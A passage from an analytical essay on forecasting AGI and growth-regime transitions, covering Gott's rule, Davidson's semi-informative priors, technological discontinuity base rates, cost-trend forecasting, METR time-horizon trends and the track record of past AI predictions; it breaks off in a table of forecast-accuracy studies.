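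We have no such knowledge about growth regimes, but Caves also finds a mistake in the argument that does apply to them. Suppose regimes lasting 300 years and regimes lasting 3,000 years are equally common. Someone who arrives at a random moment and finds a regime in progress is ten times as likely to be in a long one, because long regimes take up more time. She then learns that the regime is in its 200th year. The chance of arriving in that particular year is 1 in 300 for a short regime and 1 in 3,000 for a long one, so this evidence favors a short regime by a factor of ten. The two factors cancel, and the two kinds of regime are again equally likely.

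Gott's argument includes the second factor but not the first. From the regime's age, she learns only that it has lasted at least 200 years. Caves concludes that she should keep her prior over the total length, rule out the lengths that are now impossible, and rescale the remaining probabilities.

Gott's formula is then correct only under a particular prior, in which the hazard in any year is one divided by the present age. A 20-year-old regime has a 5% chance of ending within a year, and a 200-year-old one has a 0.5% chance. Caves thinks this makes sense only for something with no natural timescale. His example is the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. Gott's rule gives it a 50% chance of lasting another 123 years, but if journals have a constant hazard of 1 in 60 a year, based on roughly a human lifetime, the chance is 13%.

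Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, accepts that the factors cancel if the observer has data on how long similar things last, as with American presidents. He denies that they cancel under a vague prior, and recommends his rule mainly where no such data exist. We have less of this data for growth regimes than for journals or people, so the rule is more sensible here than in Caves's examples, but we also have no independent support for its result.

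Gott also reports tests of his method. When his 1993 paper came out, 44 plays and musicals were open on and off Broadway. By 2007, 40 of them had closed, all within his 95% limits. For the 313 world leaders in power on the same day, the limits were right in 295 cases and wrong in 17, with one undecided, a success rate of about 95%.

The tests support the formula less than they seem to. The upper limit is 1,521 times the lower one, so it would be hard to miss very often. The tests also average over many cases of different ages. On any given day, few leaders are in the first or last fortieth of their time in office, whatever the usual length of a term. When Caves suggested a test on dogs, Gott replied that the formula should work for the sample as a whole, but that nobody should apply it to only the youngest or oldest dogs. The present growth regime is a single case of known age, so if that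 age is misleading, averaging over other regimes can't correct the error.

Gott would not use the rule at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin, which makes their timing special. A forecaster who asks about the pace of change because the present looks unprecedented is in a similar position. If she is right about the present, she isn't observing the regime at a random moment, and it may end sooner than the rule implies. If people in every period have thought their own time was unprecedented, her timing is ordinary. She has to decide between these possibilities before she can use the rule.

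Sevilla and Erdil's formula also has this problem. They note that adding the extra success has the same effect as assuming that the observer is equally likely to be at any point in the waiting time.

### Semi-informative priors

Davidson keeps Laplace's trials but replaces the 50% chance of success in the first one. He calls the result a semi-informative prior, because it uses some information about how difficult similar projects have been but none about how close AI researchers are to their goal. It has four inputs:

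| Input | What it determines | Laplace's rule | Davidson's central case for calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | How likely the first trial is to succeed | 1/2 | 1/300 |
| Virtual successes | How slowly failures lower that probability | 1 | 1 |
| Start date | When the count of failures begins | 1956 | 1956 |
| Trial definition | What counts as one attempt | One year | One year |

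The 1/300 comes from the reference classes in the first section. Virtual successes are the extra successes that a forecaster adds to the real record. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance of success in the next trial is

1 / (N + n/v)

Davidson chose v, the number of virtual successes, by asking how much a failure should change someone's estimate. Suppose the estimate starts at a 1/100 chance of success per year, and fifty years pass without success. If v is 0.1, the estimate falls to 1/600, which he finds far too large a drop because fifty failures aren't very surprising at those odds. If v is 10, it falls only to 1/105, which he finds too small a drop. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and a value of 1 lowers the estimate to 1/150.

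With one virtual success, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m / (N + n + m − 1)

For AGI by 2036, this is 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1), or 4.2%. Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's 16/81 again. The −1 makes almost no difference when N is large, and without it the formula is Gott's rule with N years added to the wait. Davidson's prior is therefore like assuming that AI researchers had already failed for 300 years when they met at Dartmouth. It gives them about a 50% chance of succeeding within N years of that meeting.

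The other inputs matter less. Reducing the virtual successes to 0.5 lowers the probability from 4.2% to 3.6%. Starting in 5000 BC gives a misleading 0.2%. To correct this, Davidson weights each year by the technological progress made in it, using French output per person as a rough measure. The seven thousand years before 1956 then count as 139 modern years, and the probability is 3.1%. Weighting by population instead gives 2.9%, and weighting by economic growth gives 2.7%.

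### What a long wait implies

Sixty-four years without AGI sounds like strong evidence that it is difficult. How strong it is depends on what people expected at the start. If the first-trial probability was 1/N, with one virtual success, the chance of going 64 years without success was (N − 1)/(N + 63):

| First-trial probability | Chance of no AGI between 1956 and 2020 | Chance of AGI in the next year, after those failures |
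|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 1/66 |
| 1/50 | 43% | 1/114 |
| 1/300 | 82% | 1/364 |
| 1/1000 | 94% | 1/1064 |

The wait is strong evidence against Laplace's prior. Someone who in 1956 gave equal weight to Laplace's prior and a first-trial probability of 1/300 should have given Laplace's prior less than 2% of the weight by 2020. But the wait hardly distinguishes the more cautious priors from one another, with a Bayes factor of only about 2.2 in favour of 1/1000 over 1/50.

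Davidson therefore argues that the failure to build AGI so far is a weak reason to think it unlikely by 2036. A probability well below 5% has to come mainly from an initial belief that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, or from evidence that his framework leaves out. Two hundred years of industrial growth without another transition should likewise do little to change the view of someone who, like Ben in the first section, expects transitions to be rare.

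### Changing the clock

Counting in calendar years treats 1960 and 2020 as equally good opportunities to build AGI, although far more people were working on it in 2020. A forecaster who thinks the present is unusual can account for this by counting effort instead of years.

If the number of researchers grows by 11% a year, about half of all the research ever done took place in the last seven years, and the next sixteen will contain more than four times as much as all previous years combined. With Laplace's rule, changing the trial from a calendar year to a year of work by one researcher raises Davidson's probability of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 71%. He doesn't trust either number, since both start from a 50% chance on the first trial, but the difference between them comes entirely from how a trial is defined.

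The same change would transform Gott's estimate for economic growth. In an economy that has always grown by 3% a year, the next century will produce about eighteen times as much as the entire past. If we measure the age of the regime by the amount it has produced, the chance that it ends within a century rises from one in three to 95%. A forecaster who made the same calculation a hundred years ago would have been wrong. When a quantity grows exponentially, measuring age by that quantity always makes the future look much larger than the past, so the rule predicts an imminent end at every date.

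Davidson avoids this by defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total AI research done so far. He justifies this with Jones's growth model, taking λ to be 1. Adding up progress over time then makes the level of technology proportional to R^(1/β), where R is this total and β, as before, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Every 1% increase in R therefore improves technology by the same percentage. Davidson assumes each such improvement has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

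On this clock, a field moves faster if its research grows faster. American research as a whole grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, and Davidson treats this as the typical growth behind his figure of 1/300. His best estimate for AI research, based on the number of published papers, is about 11%. At that rate, each calendar year contains about two and a half typical years of progress. The 64 years since 1956 count as about 159, and the sixteen years to 2036 count as about 40:

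40 / (300 + 159 + 40) ≈ 8%

This is twice the calendar-year estimate, rather than two and a half times, because the faster clock also increases the number of past failures.

Davidson's other clock measures computation, and each 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used to develop an AI system counts as a trial. In one version, the clock starts at about 10^21 operations, his estimate of what it would take to run a human brain for two weeks, because he thinks developers would need at least that long to test an AGI. He then assumes a 50% chance of AGI by 10^41 operations, which is twenty tenfold increases later and is an estimate of all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution. By 2020, OpenAI had trained its language model GPT-3 with about 3 × 10^23 operations, so about 2.5 of the twenty tenfold increases had passed without AGI.

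Davidson expected the price of computation to fall a hundredfold by 2036. He also considered two levels of spending on the largest system, which had cost about $4.6 million in 2020. If spending rose to $100 million, there would be about 3.3 more tenfold increases by 2036, and if it rose to $100 billion, there would be about 6.3:

3.3 / (20 + 2.5 + 3.3) ≈ 13%

6.3 / (20 + 2.5 + 6.3) ≈ 22%

In both cases, more time passes on the clock between 2020 and 2036 than had passed before 2020, largely because the clock started so late. When Davidson starts it in 1956 instead, his estimate is about 10%. He weights the two start dates equally and gets about 15%.

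### Davidson's final estimates

Davidson combines the three clocks and gives some weight to AGI being impossible. He updates all the weights to reflect that no one had built AGI by 2020.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
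| Initial weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **Probability of AGI by 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| **Probability of AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The low and high cases also use different start dates, and the high case puts 80% of its weight on a start date of 2000. Epoch AI reports that the central distribution reaches 10% around 2044 and doesn't reach 50% until after 2100. Davidson set the weights by intuition, so the range from 1% to 18% is not a statistical margin of error but shows how much his own reasonable choices can change the estimate.

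The first-trial probability is the most arbitrary of these choices. Davidson admits that someone could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three in either direction, perhaps more. On the calendar-year clock, the probability by 2036 is about 16/(N + 80). If N is much larger than 80, this is close to 16/N, so the wait barely changes the forecast that the chosen first-trial probability already implied. If N is small, the probability approaches 20% but can't exceed it, so a forecaster who accepts a clock that started in 1956 and one virtual success needs other evidence to justify a higher probability.

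For a transition in economic growth, the first-trial probability would be even harder to estimate, with only two earlier cases to go on.

### Whether the chance stays the same

All of these rules treat a failed trial as a reason to think that the task is harder than it seemed, but work can also accumulate across trials. Someone writing a 300-page book at a page a day can't finish on the first day but is almost certain to finish by the 300th. After 290 days, a reader who knew only that the book was still unfinished would think it was a long way off, when about ten days of work remained. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* contains a version of this objection, that better technology should make AGI more likely over time even if every attempt so far has failed.

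Davidson accepts that a constant chance of success is unrealistic, but argues that this matters less than one might expect. He compared his model with others in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. In those models, the chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After about fifty years, it is within a factor of two of the chance in his simpler model, because a forecaster who doesn't know how many steps remain has to allow for the possibility that there is only one.

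This is a good defence for someone who has no idea how much work is left, but someone who can see how far the work has progressed should use that evidence. Davidson thought his near-term probabilities were too high because the AI systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. Once systems improve, the same kind of evidence can raise the probabilities, but a prior based only on the wait can't take it into account. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, the calendar-year estimate for 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.6%, regardless of what AI systems have learned to do in the meantime.

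By contrast, Sarma and colleagues report that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computation have all shifted towards earlier dates for AGI over the past five years, and that the central estimates from the markets and models now fall in the 2030s. To move from Davidson's central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 to even odds, a forecaster needs evidence with a Bayes factor of about 12. The required factor is less than 5 starting from his high estimate of 18%, and 99 starting from his low estimate of 1%.

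## Estimating from the histories of other technologies

Waiting-time rules use only the fact that a technology hasn't arrived yet. Technologies that already exist have fuller records of prices, speeds and sizes, from which a forecaster can estimate two kinds of base rate: how often progress has jumped far ahead of its earlier trend, and how closely it has kept to the trend the rest of the time.

### How often progress jumps

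AI Impacts, a research group interested in the future of AI, looked for jumps, or discontinuities, in the histories of ships, bridges, explosives and other technologies in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). The group measured each discontinuity by how many years sooner the progress came than it would have at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity had been rising by 2 a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If it now stands at 800, it has gained 200 in five years. That gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

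AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it is worth at least a hundred years, and robust if a researcher judged that the new point clearly broke with an established trend. When the earlier record is sparse or erratic, a point can lie far above the best guess at the trend without being much of a surprise. The group studied 38 trends and found at least one large, robust discontinuity in 12 of them, or 32%. Ten events caused them all:

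| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
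| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | About 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

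Some famous advances are missing from the table. Penicillin didn't cause a jump of even ten years in the decline of American syphilis deaths, and no chess program between 1984 and 2018 caused one in the playing strength of the best programs.

On average, each trend had 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year, which implies about a 3% chance of one in thirty years. This rate is probably too high for technologies in general, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that might have had discontinuities. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the group collected about ninety suggestions by asking people, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs, then pursued the cases for which it could find data. The group therefore treats its 32% as something like an upper bound, although it studied some trends for only short periods and may have missed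 discontinuities outside them.

AI Impacts' estimate of how often technologies jump ahead rose as it searched for cases. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* called the base rate "extremely low", at a time when the group had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. It eventually counted 88, although it judged only 20 of them robust. Many turned up where nobody had been looking for them, so a forecaster who can't think of many examples shouldn't conclude that jumps are rare.

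### A sample not chosen for its jumps

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies, from aviation to roller coasters, from a Wikipedia list. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which gives a base rate of 24%. He then guessed that only a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for being large and robust, which lowers the rate to 8%.

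Earlier work by AI Impacts provides a small check on that guess. It covered seven of the technologies that Sempere rated as big and found large, robust discontinuities in three. If the same proportion of his 12 had such discontinuities, the rate would be about five in 50, or 10%.

To get a yearly rate, Sempere measured how long each technology had existed before its first big jump, starting the clock in 1750 for older technologies and leaving out printing. The average was 88 years, so he put the hazard at about 1% a year for a technology that ever jumps. Over thirty years this gives

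0.08 × (1 − 0.99^30) ≈ 2%

or 6% if we start from 24% instead of 8%. The range includes AI Impacts' 3%, but the agreement shouldn't inspire much confidence. When Sempere started the clock at the first mention of each technology, the average wait was 1,055 years and the hazard fell to 0.1% a year. The averages also leave out technologies whose first jump is still to come, and which will have waited longer.

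Sempere made his judgments quickly, and he suspected that his interest in discontinuities had led him to see too many. For example, he counted the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made integrated circuits practical, as a possible big jump. Critics replied that the MOSFET was at first slower and less reliable than the transistors it later replaced, and that the computation a dollar could buy had improved at about the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959.

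### Which measure jumps

The MOSFET may have been a jump in what engineers could eventually build, but not in the cost of computation. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in destruction per dollar. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

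The same problem arises with the language model GPT-3. It was ten times the size of the largest model from a few months earlier, but its error in predicting text fell about as much as researchers expected from earlier results. Some forecasters argued that it might still have been a jump in reasoning or in writing code. If a jump on any of several measures counts, the base rate has to be higher. With five independent measures that each have a 3% chance of jumping in thirty years, the chance that at least one does is 14%.

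Whether a point counts as a jump also depends on the curve a researcher fits to the earlier points. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the growth of British warships had been closer to a hyperbolic curve that reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead. The curve would have predicted later ship sizes very badly, since nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

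Sometimes a jump in one measure results from steady progress in another. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further each year, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly the whole way. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 was about as fast as the record liner of 1909, so with enough fuel it would have reached the ships' record speed only six years early. By the time planes had the range, in 1919, they were four times as fast as the liners. AI Impacts notes that intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern, and that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

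One critic of the project objected that researchers who search enough archives can make almost anything look continuous, even the industrial revolution. The critic asked whether the growth of large ships had seemed continuous to the Aztecs or to Tokugawa Japan. European shipbuilders had improved their designs over centuries, but people elsewhere encountered the results all at once.

This is a good objection to using these base rates to estimate how often people will be surprised. Only someone who knows the trend can see that a new ship fits it, so most people will experience more jumps than AI Impacts counts. The objection is weaker when the base rates are used to estimate how fast ships will improve, because the shipbuilders' records are then the right ones to use. The growth of the whole economy is a separate question. The economy has had only two transitions, and none of the ten events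 in the table was a third.

### Costs as a random walk

Even in AI Impacts' collection, large, robust discontinuities account for only 14% of the total progress in an average trend. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) measures how predictable ordinary progress is, using the costs of 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, household appliances and beer.

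They began with a general version of Moore's law. Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In the general version, the cost of a technology falls by roughly the same percentage each year. Let y be the natural logarithm of the cost in year t. Then

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the usual yearly change and n(t) is a random shock with a standard deviation of K. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The shocks are permanent, so a bad year raises the expected cost in every later year. For solar panels, μ is −0.10 and K is 0.15. In a typical year the cost falls by about 10%, but a fall of 22% or a rise of 5% wouldn't be unusual.

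A forecaster who doesn't know μ can use the average change over the last m years and extend it τ years into the future. Her forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will accumulate, which contributes τ·K² to the variance of the error. Her estimate of μ also has a variance of K²/m, because it is an average of m noisy changes, and using the wrong rate for τ years contributes τ²·K²/m. The typical error in y is therefore

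K × √(τ + τ²/m)

With ten years of data and a forecast twenty years ahead, m = 10 and τ = 20, so this is

K × √(20 + 400/10) = K × √60 ≈ 7.7 × K

For solar panels, 7.7 × 0.15 is about 1.16, so the forecast would typically be wrong by a factor of e^1.16, or 3.2. The trend implies the cost falls to 14% of its present level in twenty years, and one standard deviation either side of that gives a range from 4% to 43%.

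In this example, two thirds of the variance comes from not knowing the true rate. Forty years of data would reduce the typical error from a factor of 3.2 to 2.3. Even an infinitely long record would leave it at about 2, because future shocks are unpredictable.

Farmer and Lafond backtested the formula. They dropped 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement and, for the other 53, made a forecast from every possible past year using only the latest five yearly changes. This produced 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with τ about as the formula implies, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as it implies at every horizon, probably because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Allowing for this raises the typical error in the solar example from a factor of 3.2 to a factor of 4.7. There was also some evidence that progress was slower than forecast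 at horizons beyond eleven years, though there were fewer data.

These results are impressive, especially since each forecast used so little data. But Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies by looking at their whole records, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have done. They dropped 13 others, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose over the period. The errors they measured are therefore a guide to technologies that will keep improving, and a forecaster who isn't sure that a technology will keep improving should expect larger errors.

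They also found little sign of extreme shocks, which is hard to reconcile with AI Impacts' results. In AI Impacts' trends, 1.4% of new data points were large, robust discontinuities. The 53 cost records contain about a thousand yearly figures, so the same rate would produce about 14 jumps of at least a century of progress each. For a technology whose cost falls by 7% a year, each jump would cut the cost more than a thousandfold.

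Part of the difference must come from AI Impacts' search for jumps, and part probably comes from what each group measured. AI Impacts mostly tracked the best performance anyone had achieved, which a single ambitious project such as the *Great Eastern* or the Paris Gun can raise enormously. An average price changes only when a whole industry learns to make something more cheaply. The cost records therefore seem the better reference class for a prior on technology that many people use, while the records of best performance are more relevant to what one well-funded project might do.

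### Moore's law and Wright's law

In Moore's law, cost depends on the date. Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aircraft, proposed in 1936 that cost depends instead on experience, falling by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) backtested both laws and several alternatives on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate.

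Moore's law and Wright's law did about equally well because production usually grows exponentially. Under Wright's law, cost is proportional to x^(−w), where x is cumulative production and w measures how much experience helps. If x grows at a steady rate g, then x^(−w) falls at the steady rate w × g, which is Moore's law. For example, if each doubling of cumulative production takes three years and cuts costs by 20%, costs fall by about 7% a year under either law.

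The two laws make different predictions only when the growth rate of production changes. If a boom made production double every eighteen months, Wright's law would predict that costs fall twice as fast, while Moore's law would predict no change. A forecaster who thinks the present is unprecedented because of a surge in investment needs to know which law is right, but the historical data contain too few surges and slumps to show which. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the errors of the two laws usually have the same sign and a similar size. Agreement between them is therefore not independent confirmation of a forecast.

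More recent data support the general method. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) reports that renewable energy costs have typically stayed within the 95% ranges of forecasts like Farmer and Lafond's. Solar panels provide a rough check. They cost $0.82 a watt in 2013, and a steady decline at μ = −0.10 implies $0.30 in 2023, which is close to Baumgärtner and Farmer's actual figure of about $0.26, in slightly different dollars.

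They also show how a smooth trend can end without a shock. Since 1980, the cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, haven't fallen at all. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, so the total falls more slowly. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. They expect solar power, whose installation costs have fallen as fast as panel costs, to reach about $8 in 2050.

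The solar forecast uses Moore's law, whose predictions may soon differ from those of Wright's law. If solar and wind power kept growing at their present rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Under Wright's law, slower growth in production means that costs fall more slowly, and solar power would cost $12 to $15 in 2050, up to nearly twice as much as under Moore's law. Baumgärtner and Farmer consider this gap small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast.

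### How the window sets the rate

All these forecasts use a rate of progress that depends on which years the forecaster includes. In Farmer and Lafond's method, the average yearly change is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years. Measurements in between have no effect on it, so a different starting year can change the rate a lot even with plenty of data.

Farmer and Lafond compared windows of up to 16 years and found that longer ones gave smaller errors, as one would expect if each technology improves at a constant rate. But AI Impacts found a sharp change of rate in 15 of its 38 trends, and in 14 of those the change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but around the jump of 1987 the rate increased to 5.7 degrees a year. AI Impacts calls the link between rate changes and discontinuities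 a quick observation that needs checking. As a compromise, it keeps the old trend after one surprising point but usually starts a new one after a second in a row.

Adopting the new rate can also be a mistake. After the Pyramid of Djoser, Egyptian builders raised the height record from 62.5 metres to 146.5 metres in about a century. Someone who extended that rate would have expected buildings more than three kilometres tall by 1311, when the spire of Lincoln Cathedral broke the pyramids' record.

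METR's measurements of the length of task that AI agents can complete half the time show how much the choice of window can matter. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, fits the trend from three starting dates. The last column of the table shows how long it would take, at each rate, to get from 320 minutes, METR's estimate at the time for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, to a working month of 167 hours.

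| Data since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time to reach a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 3.6 times | 2.7 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 1.8 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1.2 years |

The gap widens quickly as the forecast gets longer. After three years, tasks are about a hundred times as long at the fastest rate as at the slowest.

If the rate has been constant since 2019, the longest window of data gives the best forecast. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, a forecast five years ahead has a typical error about 40% larger with two years of data than with seven. Testing more models within the same two years wouldn't help much, because the same shocks to the trend would affect them all. But if the rate rose around 2024, the long window includes years when progress was slower, and its forecasts will be too low. The formula can't be used to tell which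 case is true because it assumes a constant rate. It is also based on the costs of ordinary products, most of which improved by less than 15% a year, so it may not apply well to a quantity that grows severalfold each year.

METR has since lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, through a correction described in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026). A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, so it delays any forecast date by roughly one month at the fastest rate and two at the slowest. If the correction had applied only to the newest models, it would have lengthened the 89-day doubling time to about 93 days, a far smaller effect than that of the choice of window.

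Later estimates fall between the extremes. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, gave roughly four months. A four-month doubling time means eightfold growth a year, close to METR's rate for the data since 2023.

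New measurements may not settle the question soon, because METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026 that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 was about one and a half doublings short of that limit, and in March METR estimated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. That was four months after the release of Opus 4.5, whereas the slowest of the three rates implies that this much progress would take about ten. This favours the faster rates, but it is one result at the edge of what the test can measure. Until METR has longer tasks, it will struggle to tell whether the latest models are following the 89-day trend, falling behind it or pulling ahead.

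## What past forecasting errors should change

Forecasters who expect a break with the past will be told that others expected such breaks before them and were wrong. Karnofsky reports a version of this argument about AI, which holds that excited technologists have always thought transformative AI was imminent, and that because their estimates were wrong, today's probably are too. More recently, people have drawn the opposite lesson from sceptics' failure to foresee how good language models would become. Both arguments rely on forecasters' track records as evidence about the pace of change. To judge them, we need to know how often forecasters were right, how often they raised false alarms, and which changes they missed.

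### Predicted transitions that never came

Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy by reading histories of the field and tracing predictions to their original sources. He dates the peak of the hype to between 1956 and 1973, when some founders of the field thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation.

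In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines able to design better machines would set off explosive progress in science in 1978. In 1970, he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, so the wait he predicted had grown from 16 years to 24.

In 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution warned President Lyndon Johnson that computers and automatic machinery would let industry produce almost without limit while employing fewer and fewer people. The committee wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income. But American unemployment fell from about 5% that year to 3.5% in 1969, and after 1973 productivity growth slowed instead of speeding up.

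Energy forecasters made a different kind of mistake. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser quotes a 1967 forecast that installed power in the European Economic Community would rise from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. The starting figure is far too small for all power stations, so the forecast must concern nuclear power. In 2000, reactors in the Community's six 1967 members had a capacity of about 90,000 megawatts, a quarter of the forecast. Capacity had grown very fast, at 11% a year, but the forecast implied 17%.

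### Which forecasts people remember

People remember these cases and the doomsday paper of 1960 because they were bold and wrong, so the cases can't show how often forecasters raise false alarms.

Some of the best-known examples are also less bold than their reputation. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face work, so Muehlhauser doubts that he was predicting human-level AI. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article was careless, for example calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

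A 1972 survey gives a better picture of what the field believed. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. So nearly three quarters expected a longer wait than the famous optimists did, and the largest group was right that 50 years wouldn't be enough.

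Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI rather than relying on anecdotes. Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the source gave a range. If a source reported many experts, he took the median expert's date, so a survey of 67 people counts the same as one magazine quotation.

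The most popular forecast was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. It accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert and 13 of the 33 that they classed as non-expert. They also compared 15 predictions that had already failed, and found much the same pattern. Their conclusion was that experts predict no differently from amateurs or from people who turned out to be wrong. (They found little support for the theory that people predict AI just in time to save themselves from death. Of 55 predictions, only 12 fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.)

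The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. As Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains, they seem to have misread a column that recorded how someone had reached a prediction as a record of whether that person was an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong supplied new figures based on who the forecasters were:

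| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different. People working on AGI were the most optimistic, which is unsurprising, since someone who thought AGI was a century away would have been less likely to choose that career.

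Even with better labels, the comparison with failed predictions would be flawed, because the database could not have contained a success. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so every prediction had either failed or not yet come due. Until a one-time event happens, every prediction of its date that has come due will be a failure, however good the forecasters are.

For the same reason, people who keep saying that AI is twenty years away aren't necessarily making an error. If the hazard is a constant 3.4% a year, the median wait stays at twenty years until AI arrives. Forecasters who knew this hazard exactly would have been right to say "twenty years" in 1956, 1976 and 1996. In 1956, the chance that AI would still not have arrived by 2016 would have been 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in eight, which is low but not astonishingly so.

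Muehlhauser also looked at who had made the 65 forecasts in an edited version of this database. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that one blogger, Alexander Kruel, held in 2011 and 2012. (He lists another 29 as "other", but that would make 75, so the right number is probably 19.) The people who assembled the database had ties to the futurists and to the website that published most of the interviews. Someone with friends in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts, and Muehlhauser advises against drawing strong conclusions from these.

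### How often long-range forecasts come true

A fairer test uses forecasts that were not chosen for their fame. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, searched for works from the 1990s that described warfare in 2020. They chose five sources, including a news magazine article, a think tank report and a novel, and extracted 81 statements, such as that an army would use an unmanned ground vehicle as a scout. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology existed. A statement counted as entirely true if anyone in any country had qualified a working system in tests, put it on sale or begun to use it, even experimentally. The assessors could also give partial credit. When they disagreed, Kott and Perconti followed the prevailing view, giving more weight to those who knew the field best.

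The average score was 0.76. Kott and Perconti compare this with three earlier studies. Fye and colleagues checked forecasts that named a year for a technological event. Albright checked forecasts made in 1967 about the year 2000, and Parente and Anderson-Parente checked 18 predictions from 1981 about mental health care thirty years later.

| Study | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|
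| Kott and Perconti | The technology exists by 2020 | 76% |
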